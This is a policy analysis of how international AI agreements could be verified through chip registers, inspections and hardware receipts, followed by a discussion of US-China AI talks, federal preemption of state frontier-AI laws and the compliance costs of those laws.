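*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates the feasibility of dozens of verification methods. "High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some invention that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. The survey's time estimates cover both designing a method and introducing it.

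| Method | Feasibility | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year | Relies on owners to declare their chips |
| Register of data centres | High | Under 1 year | May have to include thousands of sites without AI chips |
| Counting chips at declared sites | High | Under 1 year | Inspectors need to enter |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year | Can't reliably tell AI data centres from others |
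| Joint watch on everything carried in or out | High | Under 2 years | Doesn't cover data sent by cable |
| Slow links between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years | New training methods may need less communication |
| Repeating parts of declared jobs | Medium | 1–5 years | Needs the developer's code and data |
| Keeping weights in the data centre that trained them | Medium | 1–5 years | Has to stop the host government's own staff |
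| Sealed processor beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years | Needs new hardware that both sides trust |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these ratings. They also assume that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they call very optimistic. The ratings are therefore best used as a rough guide to the order in which the methods could become available.

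A basic system would start with each government declaring its data centres and chips in a register. Foreign inspectors would then identify a random sample of the chips at each site. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits would prevent the owner from moving chips to another building to be counted twice. The inspectors would learn how many chips each site had, but would not see any code.

They would then need to know what the chips were doing. One less intrusive method is to arrange the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's questions and answers, but not the large updates that chips normally exchange during training. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code. The slow connections might also hamper permitted work with images or video.

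Repeating parts of a job would give stronger evidence. The operator would save checkpoints, training data and settings, and a verifier would rerun a few short segments to check whether each led from one checkpoint to the next. The rerun might differ slightly from the original, so the two sides would have to agree on a margin of error. They would also need a data centre that both trusted to keep the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart think could take one to six years to set up. Each government might also suspect the other of hiding a flaw in the chips.

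Someone could cheat by dividing a large training run into several smaller ones and declaring them as separate models. Scher and Thiergart suggest requiring every run to start from random weights that a verifier can reproduce. A supposedly new model that started from an old checkpoint would fail this check.

Confining weights to a few guarded sites would help governments monitor a model's use as well as its training. If every copy of Heron stayed in two buildings, inspectors could watch all the chips able to run it. Alternatively, governments could keep a small but necessary part of the model, such as one layer, at a jointly monitored site. Other data centres could do most of the computation but would need that site for every answer. The host government might still train a replacement for the missing layer.

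### Receipts for a chip's time

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a device intended to replace many of these inspections. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a small "guarantee processor", which could monitor everything going in and out of the chip. The processor would sign statements about the chip's work. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase the signing key and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designs would be public so both governments could examine them.

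The processors could combine signed statements from many chips into one claim, for example that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. They could also certify that nobody had trained a model above that limit on a particular set of chips.

Receipts can show that a job did not run only if they account for all of a chip's time. Suppose each receipt gives a job's start and end times, what the job was and how many operations it took. The verifier checks that no chip has two receipts for the same hour, adds up the hours and subtracts the total from the hours available. Any time left over has to count as possible cheating, because the records look the same whether a chip was broken or its owner was hiding a job.

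Take 1,000 H100s over a 30-day month, or 720,000 chip-hours. If receipts cover 97 per cent, 21,600 chip-hours remain. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips could do this much in that time:

21,600 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about one part in 3,200 of the 10^26 limit. These chips could not have reached the limit in a month even with no receipts at all, so the receipts matter mainly for smaller jobs and for the site's share of a larger run. The missing 3 per cent could hide any of the following:

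- **Fine-tuning Heron.** All 1,000 chips could work for 21.6 hours, enough to train the model on about five billion more tokens. That might be enough to remove its safeguards.
- **Running a stolen copy.** Thirty chips could work all month. They would fill three servers of eight chips, each able to run the compressed version of Heron.
- **Training a small model.** The operator could train a model with seven billion weights from scratch on about 740 billion tokens.

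The same percentage is much more serious across a whole country. For a million H100s, 3 per cent of a year's computing is 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train Heron three times. Receipts would have to cover more than 99.2 per cent of the chips' time to leave less than 10^26 FLOP unexplained.

The receipts must also record all the computation the chips performed. Scher and Thiergart warn that a training run declared at 10^25 FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10^25, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. If receipts recorded only the declared figure, the difference could look like unused capacity or hide a second job.

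A version of the device that sits beside existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to make and install. Installers would first have to find the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that early versions may have to compromise on security. That would be a serious weakness against a government with its own chip laboratories.

### The Secure Chips Agreement and a global registry

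Governments also need a reason to accept such checks. Belfield proposes to offer them access to the best chips. His Secure Chips Agreement would work alongside a new international AI agency, which would set safety and security standards and monitor whether countries met them. It has four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identifier, and a registry records its transfers from factory to destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
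2. Each holder signs for the chips it receives. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible, and random audits test the registry.
3. New chips must have security features, which could include location checks, limits on networking and a remote way to disable them.
4. Members stop selling advanced chips to countries that don't take part in the agency.

The last phase copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that don't accept the IAEA's safeguards. Belfield argues that the threat would work because chips soon become outdated, so a country can't stay competitive by stockpiling them.

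The agreement would be more useful among American allies than between rivals. Belfield expects that China would probably stay out because it objects to chip export controls and the United States fears espionage. In 2024 he judged that smuggling was fairly insignificant, which looks too optimistic given Epoch AI's later estimate that at least 290,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled. He also judged that China was years or decades away from a chip industry able to replace imports. That is less certain now that a Chinese project has further trained DeepSeek models on Huawei chips, and withholding Nvidia's products has less effect on a country that can make tolerable substitutes.

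*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide registry of chip supply. The registry would be part of a system for tracing components, chips and users from the factory to the developer, alongside production quotas and hardware limits on training. The aim is to let governments halt any training run above an agreed size. One author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. The paper takes most of its mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, so it is not independent evidence that the methods would work.

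### The comparison with nuclear material

Both proposals borrow from nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors take a plant's opening stock of material, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with the stock they measure. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant handled 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, 80 kg could disappear within the margin of error. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

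Chips are in some ways easier to account for. Inspectors can count them exactly, and each can have its own identifier. Fewer companies are also involved in making them. Belfield notes that each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies.

However, a dangerous quantity of chips is harder to define than a dangerous quantity of plutonium. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. A registry that left out small clusters would therefore soon miss capable models.

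The comparison fails for weights because files can be copied. A plant that loses 8 kg of plutonium to theft can find the shortage in its accounts, but the accounts for Heron would still balance after someone copied it. Governments would have to guard every way out of the building from the start of training, and they could not undo even one failure.

### Chips that nobody declares

The most serious objection to all these schemes is that inspectors can check only the chips they know about. Scher and Thiergart think a government that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000. An H100 cluster of that size needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. The survey cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and any of them could hold such a cluster. More efficient chips will need less power.

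Twenty such clusters would contain 100,000 H100s. Working together at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could do 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, or about 38 days if dividing the work made it take 30 per cent longer. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, enough for 132 clusters of this size. Many of those chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, but a new registry would depend on their owners to declare them.

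Supporters of verification reply that inspectors should start with the chip factories. Fewer than 20 make the most advanced chips, and a secret one would be very hard to build. If inspectors counted every new chip as it left the factory, the hidden stock could not grow. Inspectors would need access to China's factories as well as Taiwan's. Chips already hidden would fall behind new ones, but better training methods would still let their owners build stronger models each year.

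People can also expose secret projects that satellites miss. Such a project would need skilled engineers and large purchases of equipment, so Scher and Thiergart recommend protection for whistleblowers, including guaranteed asylum. Dividing a project among many sites makes each site less conspicuous but creates more chances of discovery. If each of 20 sites had a 10 per cent chance of being exposed in a year, independently of the others, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one was exposed that year.

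These replies are stronger for future chips than for those already sold. Governments that signed an agreement soon would probably have to accept an unknown number of hidden chips, perhaps enough for a frontier training run. Inspections could make cheating slower and riskier, but they could not show that a country had declared everything.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are still far from such inspections. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their Washington summit in September they agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said the talks cover the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November.

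The published terms of the US-China channel for AI incidents don't mention chip registers, inspections or custody of weights. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that they also don't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested the talks could deal with AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

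In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first need to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. American state laws on frontier AI would be a poor basis for this because they generally require a developer to report stolen weights only after someone has been hurt, so Washington might learn of a theft too late to warn anyone.

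Bessent said in November that the United States and China were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Learning how a rival tests its models could help each government design checks, but it would not let either confirm the other's results.

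Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Trump said there that the United States opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have confirmed that the round of talks planned for November had taken place.

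The clearest later result is a promise about weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has announced a way to check this. Even sealed processors might not be enough, because an army could replace the monitored chips in its weapons once a war began.

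## Should one federal standard replace the state laws?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, but Congress has not. Some members of Congress want a federal law that would override much of what the states have done. Lawyers call this preemption. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can bar states from regulating a subject. Courts also set aside a state law if it is impossible to obey both that law and a federal one, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

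A federal law might give developers 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights. If the law were a ceiling, no state could require anything different. If it were a floor, a state could require a report within 24 hours, but the federal law would override a state rule that allowed 15 days. Congress could also suspend state laws for some years, with or without a federal rule in their place.

### From a moratorium to a floor

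In 2025 the House version of the budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models and systems for ten years and put almost nothing in their place. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which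 federal law would override conflicting state AI laws.

Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state law this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but pressure from Washington may affect what states do. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and the developer xAI. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill then died in the state Senate, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

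Congress returned to the subject on 4 June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would impose federal duties on frontier developers and suspend for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that technology companies would use the suspension to challenge state laws in court. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

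The sponsors then broke up the draft. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July. Its preemption is narrower than the draft's but has no end date.

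On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the bill's standard a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

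The July bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The new majority will lack the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds of both houses needed to override a veto. The Associated Press reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. On 1 December, Butler, Fiefia and Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), discussed preemption at a conference in Washington. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that none of them predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

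### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its rule on stolen weights is much stronger than the states' rules. Any unauthorised access to, or theft of, a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

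In the earlier example, a thief copies Heron on 1 March, the developer finds out on 3 March, and a patient dies in a cyberattack on 1 June. The federal report would be due by 6 March, while the state laws would require nothing until after the death. The federal duty would cover every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The Act would also require large developers to explain how they secure "nonpublic" weights. That word is clearer than the states' "unreleased", because Heron's weights would plainly remain nonpublic while customers used the model through a chat page. The Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for these security plans within 180 days, and could presumably require an inventory of copies.

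A developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. That would cover many of the well-funded start-ups that the states' $500 million revenue test exempts.

The Commerce Department could also order the suspension of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. By default, the order would cover compressed and fine-tuned versions, and later models trained largely on the suspended model's answers. A developer could hardly carry out such an order without knowing where all the copies were. But the Act itself would not require a log of copies and transfers, or place custody duties on a cloud provider that only hosts the weights.

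### Section 9(b) and the security of weights

Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports, and disclosures about catastrophic risk. Despite the word "new", a court would probably apply the ban to existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. The clause forbids states to enforce such laws as well as to adopt them, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names those states' laws as its targets.

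The effect on weights depends on the kind of duty. The answers below are a reading of the July text, which no court has interpreted.

| State duty | Would section 9(b) bar it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports stolen weights to the state | Yes | The text expressly lists theft of weights and unauthorised access to them |
| Developer publishes how it secures weights | Probably | This discloses how it manages catastrophic risk |
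| Developer lets an outsider audit that security | Probably | The audit area includes access to weights for this purpose |
| Developer follows the security plan it has published | Unclear | This is a duty to act, but state laws tie it to a duty to publish |
| Developer encrypts weights and logs every copy | Probably not | This is not a disclosure, an audit or a report |
| Cloud provider that trains no models logs the copies it hosts | Probably not | The clause protects only developers |

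A state could therefore order Heron's developer to log every copy, but probably could not send an auditor to check the log or require a report when a copy went missing. After a theft, a prosecutor might still obtain the log under general criminal law, but the thief would already have a head start. The logging requirement could also fail under ordinary conflict preemption if it conflicted with the Commerce Department's security rules.

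States could not easily avoid the clause by renaming a duty. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that courts often look at what a law does as well as how it describes itself. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on certain pork sales because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from giving. Bullock was writing about the June draft, which was worded differently, but a court that took the same approach to section 9(b) would probably treat a compulsory "custody notice" about stolen weights as an incident report.

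A more serious problem is that the Act would bar states from regulating models it does not cover. The federal duty to report a theft would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but section 9(b) would stop states from requiring such reports for any AI model. If someone stole a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the federal rule would not apply, and no state could require a report through a law aimed at AI developers.

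The gap would probably widen, because the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it. If training methods improve at the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, a developer could match Heron after two years with about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far below the threshold.

Trahan's floor would let states cover these smaller models, but somebody would have to decide which state laws were "more protective". For example, a state might require a report within 24 hours, but only if the theft had injured someone. That law would set a shorter deadline than the federal rule but cover fewer thefts. A judge who compared the laws as a whole might strike it down, while one who compared them clause by clause might keep the 24-hour limit for thefts that cause injury. The final text would need to specify which comparison to use.

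### States and the data centres

Executive Order 14365 called for a legislative proposal that would leave state laws on AI compute and data centre infrastructure in place, apart from general permitting reforms. The narrower March framework would preserve states' zoning powers over where AI infrastructure goes, their generally applicable laws and their control over their own use of AI. If Congress adopted the order's broader exemption and, as section 9 does, limited preemption to developers, states would have their best chance of creating custody records by regulating data centre operators. Oregon could then require Alder, the invented American cloud company, to register the chips in its Oregon data centres and record who can switch them off.

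It is less clear that Oregon could make Alder record which models the chips were training. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the framework, which describes AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate. A chip count fairly clearly concerns infrastructure, but the hash of a training checkpoint also concerns development. Large cloud companies that train their own models could also argue that section 9(b) protects them as developers even when they host somebody else's weights.

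A state with a register would also lose track of chips that moved to a state without one. A company could truck its servers from Oregon to Idaho in a day, and Oregon's officials would have to rely on the company to tell them where the servers had gone. Congress has not enacted the order's exemption or the framework, so for now neither gives states these powers or takes any away.

### The case for one standard

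The White House, Obernolte and the technology industry group CCIA all want a national standard. Keith quotes Schruers as saying that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim is a harmonised approach. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, says that many large AI developers support disclosure and outside audits, but Associated Press finds it unclear how much oversight they would accept.

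Supporters of one standard point out that models cross state lines. Heron's weights can leave Oregon in 27 minutes, and its customers may live in all 50 states. This is a good reason for Congress to regulate, but it does not prove that states should be barred from regulating too. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. California had lost the slaughterhouse case because Congress had expressly preempted such rules, but no federal law preempted the pork law.

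The national security argument for a single federal standard is stronger. State officials rarely see intelligence about foreign spies, and Bullock thinks Illinois has only a small fraction of the federal government's capacity for complex regulation. If several states kept lists of where weights were stored, thieves could also try to steal a list from any of them. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

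But federal capacity helps little if officials choose not to use it. The FRONTIER Act would rely on the Commerce Department, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. If the department wrote weak rules, a federal ceiling would prevent states from setting stricter ones.

A single federal standard would also make records easier to match. If New York identified models by trade name and California by hash, investigators could not reliably match the two lists. Schruers warns that states may adopt different definitions of AI products. This is a good argument for a common format, but Congress could set one without barring stricter state rules. It could standardize the hashing method and site labels, for example, and still let a state require a faster report or an extra entry.

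The last argument is that duplicate rules waste effort. Schruers says they weigh most on small businesses, and CCIA claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, an estimate based on its own assumptions. Small businesses are a poor example for frontier laws, since very few could afford a training run above 10^26 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act would reduce duplicate filing without a ceiling by having developers report once to the Commerce Department. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the same reports and sue over violations, but more offices would then hold sensitive information about thefts.

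### The case for the states

EPIC and many state legislators want states to keep their authority. The dispute does not follow party lines. Fiefia is a Republican, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

Fiefia argues that states stepped in because Congress had not acted. Congress's record supports him, and Obernolte himself called the process "frustratingly slow". Bullock replies that without a federal law the executive branch will improvise, as it did with the June order against Anthropic's models. State laws could not have prevented that order or given Anthropic a right of appeal. Congress's inaction is a good reason to keep state laws until a federal one exists, but it doesn't show that all of them should stay in force afterwards.

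Fiefia also calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and some of their ideas have spread. Illinois added a yearly audit requirement to California's template, and the FRONTIER Act contains a very similar one. According to Bullock, the June draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California. But these experiments have produced few results so far. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, and none of the three states has tried a full custody record. The Carnegie Endowment's reviewers want California to get better at evaluating models itself. That might produce better evidence, but a federal ceiling could leave the state with little to enforce.

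The fear of locking in a weak standard is more convincing. Fiefia said of the June draft's suspension that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and section 9(b) has no time limit. Bullock worries that Congress could freeze a framework written for the models of 2026, because it has found passing AI laws much harder than states have. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this worry by requiring the Commerce Department to review its rules for security plans every year. However, the department could not use those rules to cover smaller models or to put new duties on cloud providers that train no models.

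Butler proposes that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them, leaving courts to resolve any direct conflicts. States could still add rules, however, so companies would continue to face a patchwork. Differing deadlines would cause little trouble, because a developer that reports every theft within 24 hours also satisfies a 72-hour rule. Incompatible demands would be a more serious problem. If one state required developers to keep staff names in custody logs for five years and another required them to delete those names after one, no developer could obey both for the same log, and Congress would have to choose between them.

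Bullock supports a narrower approach he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would displace state duties only where it imposed robust equivalents. A federal report on weight theft, in a single format, could replace the state reports on the same models. States could still cover models below the federal threshold and require data centres to log the copies they host. This looks better for tracking than section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act as written, because the Act would remove some state powers to check custody records without requiring developers to keep those records.

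## What does compliance cost, and how much of it comes from differing laws?

A single federal standard would reduce only the costs that come from having several laws. Many of the costs of tracking weights and chips would remain.

| Cost | Who pays first | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Developer; cloud provider that hosts copies | Number of copies and sites, and strength of the expected attacker |
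| Keeping and reporting records | Developer and cloud provider; regulator that reads the reports | Number of copies, transfers and incidents |
| Checking customers or chips | Cloud provider, reseller and chip exporter; regulator that inspects | Number of customers, chips and resales |
| Adapting to each further jurisdiction | Developer, and any cloud provider or exporter the law covers | Number of laws, and how much they differ |

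Customers pay part of all four costs through higher prices. They also lose time when a provider delays their account to verify their identity.

Securing the weights is probably a frontier developer's largest compliance cost. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, Heron's training run costs $167 million. If its developer hired 40 security staff at $400,000 each, including overheads, it would spend another $16 million a year. But it would probably hire many of them even if no law required it, because the weights are its main asset.

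The cost of records depends on how much proof they have to provide. A million custody entries of one kilobyte each take up only a gigabyte, so the main expense is the staff who write and reconcile them. Evidence from secure hardware could cost far more. Intel Labs' prototype lengthened training by less than 8 per cent in tests on small models. Lengthening Heron's training by 8 per cent would add about $13 million.

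### What officials have estimated

The most detailed official estimate is for the 2024 proposal on cloud customers' identity. The Department of Commerce (2024) put the cost to American providers at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department didn't know how many firms resell cloud services. The low estimate counted 25 core providers, and the high estimate added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the department thought the rule would probably not affect most of them.

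The department worked out each firm's costs from hours and wages. It valued an operations manager's time at $118 an hour and a lawyer's at $157, including overheads. Checking a new foreign customer would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. The department assumed that each firm would have 100 to 1,000 such customers a year and would update its procedures one to three times. On these figures, a firm with every duty in the proposal would pay about $18,000 to $97,000 a year. If only the 25 core providers had to comply, the total would be about $2.4 million even under the high assumptions.

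Large providers might pay more than that, because they could open far more than 1,000 foreign accounts a year. Twenty minutes is also too little time to find out who really owns a shell company. The total excludes foreign resellers' costs, and the department couldn't estimate how many resellers there were.

Much of the high estimate might also have little to do with AI. Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal's definition of cloud services includes proxy services and the systems that look up website addresses. A rule limited to companies that rent out AI chips would cover fewer firms.

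The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million on implementing the Act between 2026 and 2031. That would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at BIS, at $240,000 each per year, to write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. Regular inspections of foreign data centres would presumably need more people. The estimate covers the version that a House committee approved in March, not the later text for the defence bill.

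The Congressional Budget Office also says that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a costly mandate. Chip exporters' total costs could be higher, because the mandate covers only companies that don't need a licence, which would just have to hand over information on request. Federal law doesn't count conditions on an export licence as mandates, so the estimate leaves out the cost of the location checks. It also leaves out lost sales, although the office expects the government to refuse more licences.

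The researchers' highest estimate for running location checks was $12.5 million a year, for 500 landmarks. Spread over 100,000 chips, roughly the number Nvidia's tracking software covers, this comes to $125 per chip a year. A cloud company that rents out a chip all year at $2 an hour takes in about $17,500, so the landmarks would cost 0.7 per cent of that revenue.

California's cost estimates are for its own agencies. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the bill, the Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year to handle incident reports and risk summaries, and the Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands. An earlier version of the bill would have sent the incident reports to the state's Department of Justice and required outside audits from 2030. The department estimated that this version would cost it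 $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, for eight posts and outside consultants, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025).

California's taxpayers bear these costs. New York will charge large developers a share of its new AI office's operating expenses, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. If the office cost $3 million a year and six developers split that equally, each would pay $500,000 a year. A developer can't reduce such a fee by reusing work done for another state.

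Costs under the other laws depend heavily on details that are still undecided. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write minimum security requirements, which could determine most of a developer's costs. In Illinois, the largest new expense will probably be the yearly audit from 2028, and its price will depend on how thorough it has to be. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put compliance at about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system costing €170,000. That estimate doesn't cover general-purpose models, because legislators added the duties on those models later.

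### The claim of $600 billion

The largest figure in the preemption debate comes from CCIA, which according to CFO Dive lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that the federal government would gain $600 billion through 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. Of that, $39 billion would come from cheaper government contracts and $561 billion from extra tax revenue due to faster adoption of AI.

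To estimate the tax revenue, Wagener starts from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. The federal government collects about 17.3 per cent of GDP, so it would receive $114 billion of that. Smaller amounts for the earlier years bring the total to $561 billion.

The calculation attributes all of this gain to preemption, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. Yet Penn Wharton published its forecast in September 2025, when Congress had not preempted those laws. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion, and if it accounted for a hundredth, less than $6 billion. Wagener gives reasons why differing laws might slow adoption but doesn't measure how much they slow it.

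The saving on contracts is also based on a guess. Wagener takes a survey result that AI tools make workers 15 per cent more productive and assumes that a national standard would increase adoption by 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 per cent saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services.

Wagener's earlier estimate, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025), was less than half as large, with a gain of up to $269 billion. By November, the estimated saving on contracts had fallen from $65 billion to $39 billion, while the estimated extra tax revenue had risen from $204 billion to $561 billion. The tax figure rose because Wagener used a different forecast and a different way of adding up the gains, not because of new evidence about the cost of state laws.

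Neither estimate is much use for judging the cost of tracking model weights. Wagener counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but his list dates from 10 July, before any of the three frontier laws had been signed. His argument mainly concerns companies that sell or use AI tools across state lines, such as consultants and accountants. A duty on Heron's developer to log every copy of the weights would not stop an accountant from using Heron. Even if ten frontier developers each spent $4 million a year on compliance for a decade, the total would be $400 million, less than a thousandth of CCIA's figure.

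### Four laws compared with one

Suppose that complying with one law costs a developer *F* a year, and that each further law repeats a share *s* of the same work. The cost of *n* laws is then:

*F* × [1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *s*)]

Suppose *F* is $2 million, enough for about six full-time lawyers at the Commerce Department's hourly rate, and a company must comply with four laws, those of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. If 90 per cent of the work for each additional law has already been done for the first, the total is $2.6 million. If half has been done, the total is $5 million, and if none has, it is $8 million.

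Among the three states, the overlap is probably closer to 90 per cent for most duties. The states use the same training threshold and basic framework, so a developer can write one document and adjust it slightly for each state. Different deadlines add little work, because a developer can work to the shortest. New York can accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules, as long as the developer sends the state a copy, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's law has a similar provision. A federal reporting rule could therefore remove some duplication without preempting state law.

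The overlap is smaller for Illinois because of its audit, and for Europe because the code requires a registry of storage locations. The table gives each law its own share of repeated work and divides the extra cost into two parts. All the figures are assumptions.

| Law | Work repeated | Cost of duties not already met | Cost of dealing with a separate law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | None, as the first law | $2.0 million | None | $2.0 million |
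| New York | 90 per cent | None | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Illinois | 60 per cent | $0.6 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| European Union | 50 per cent | $0.8 million | $0.2 million | $1.0 million |
| All four | | $3.4 million | $0.6 million | $4.0 million |

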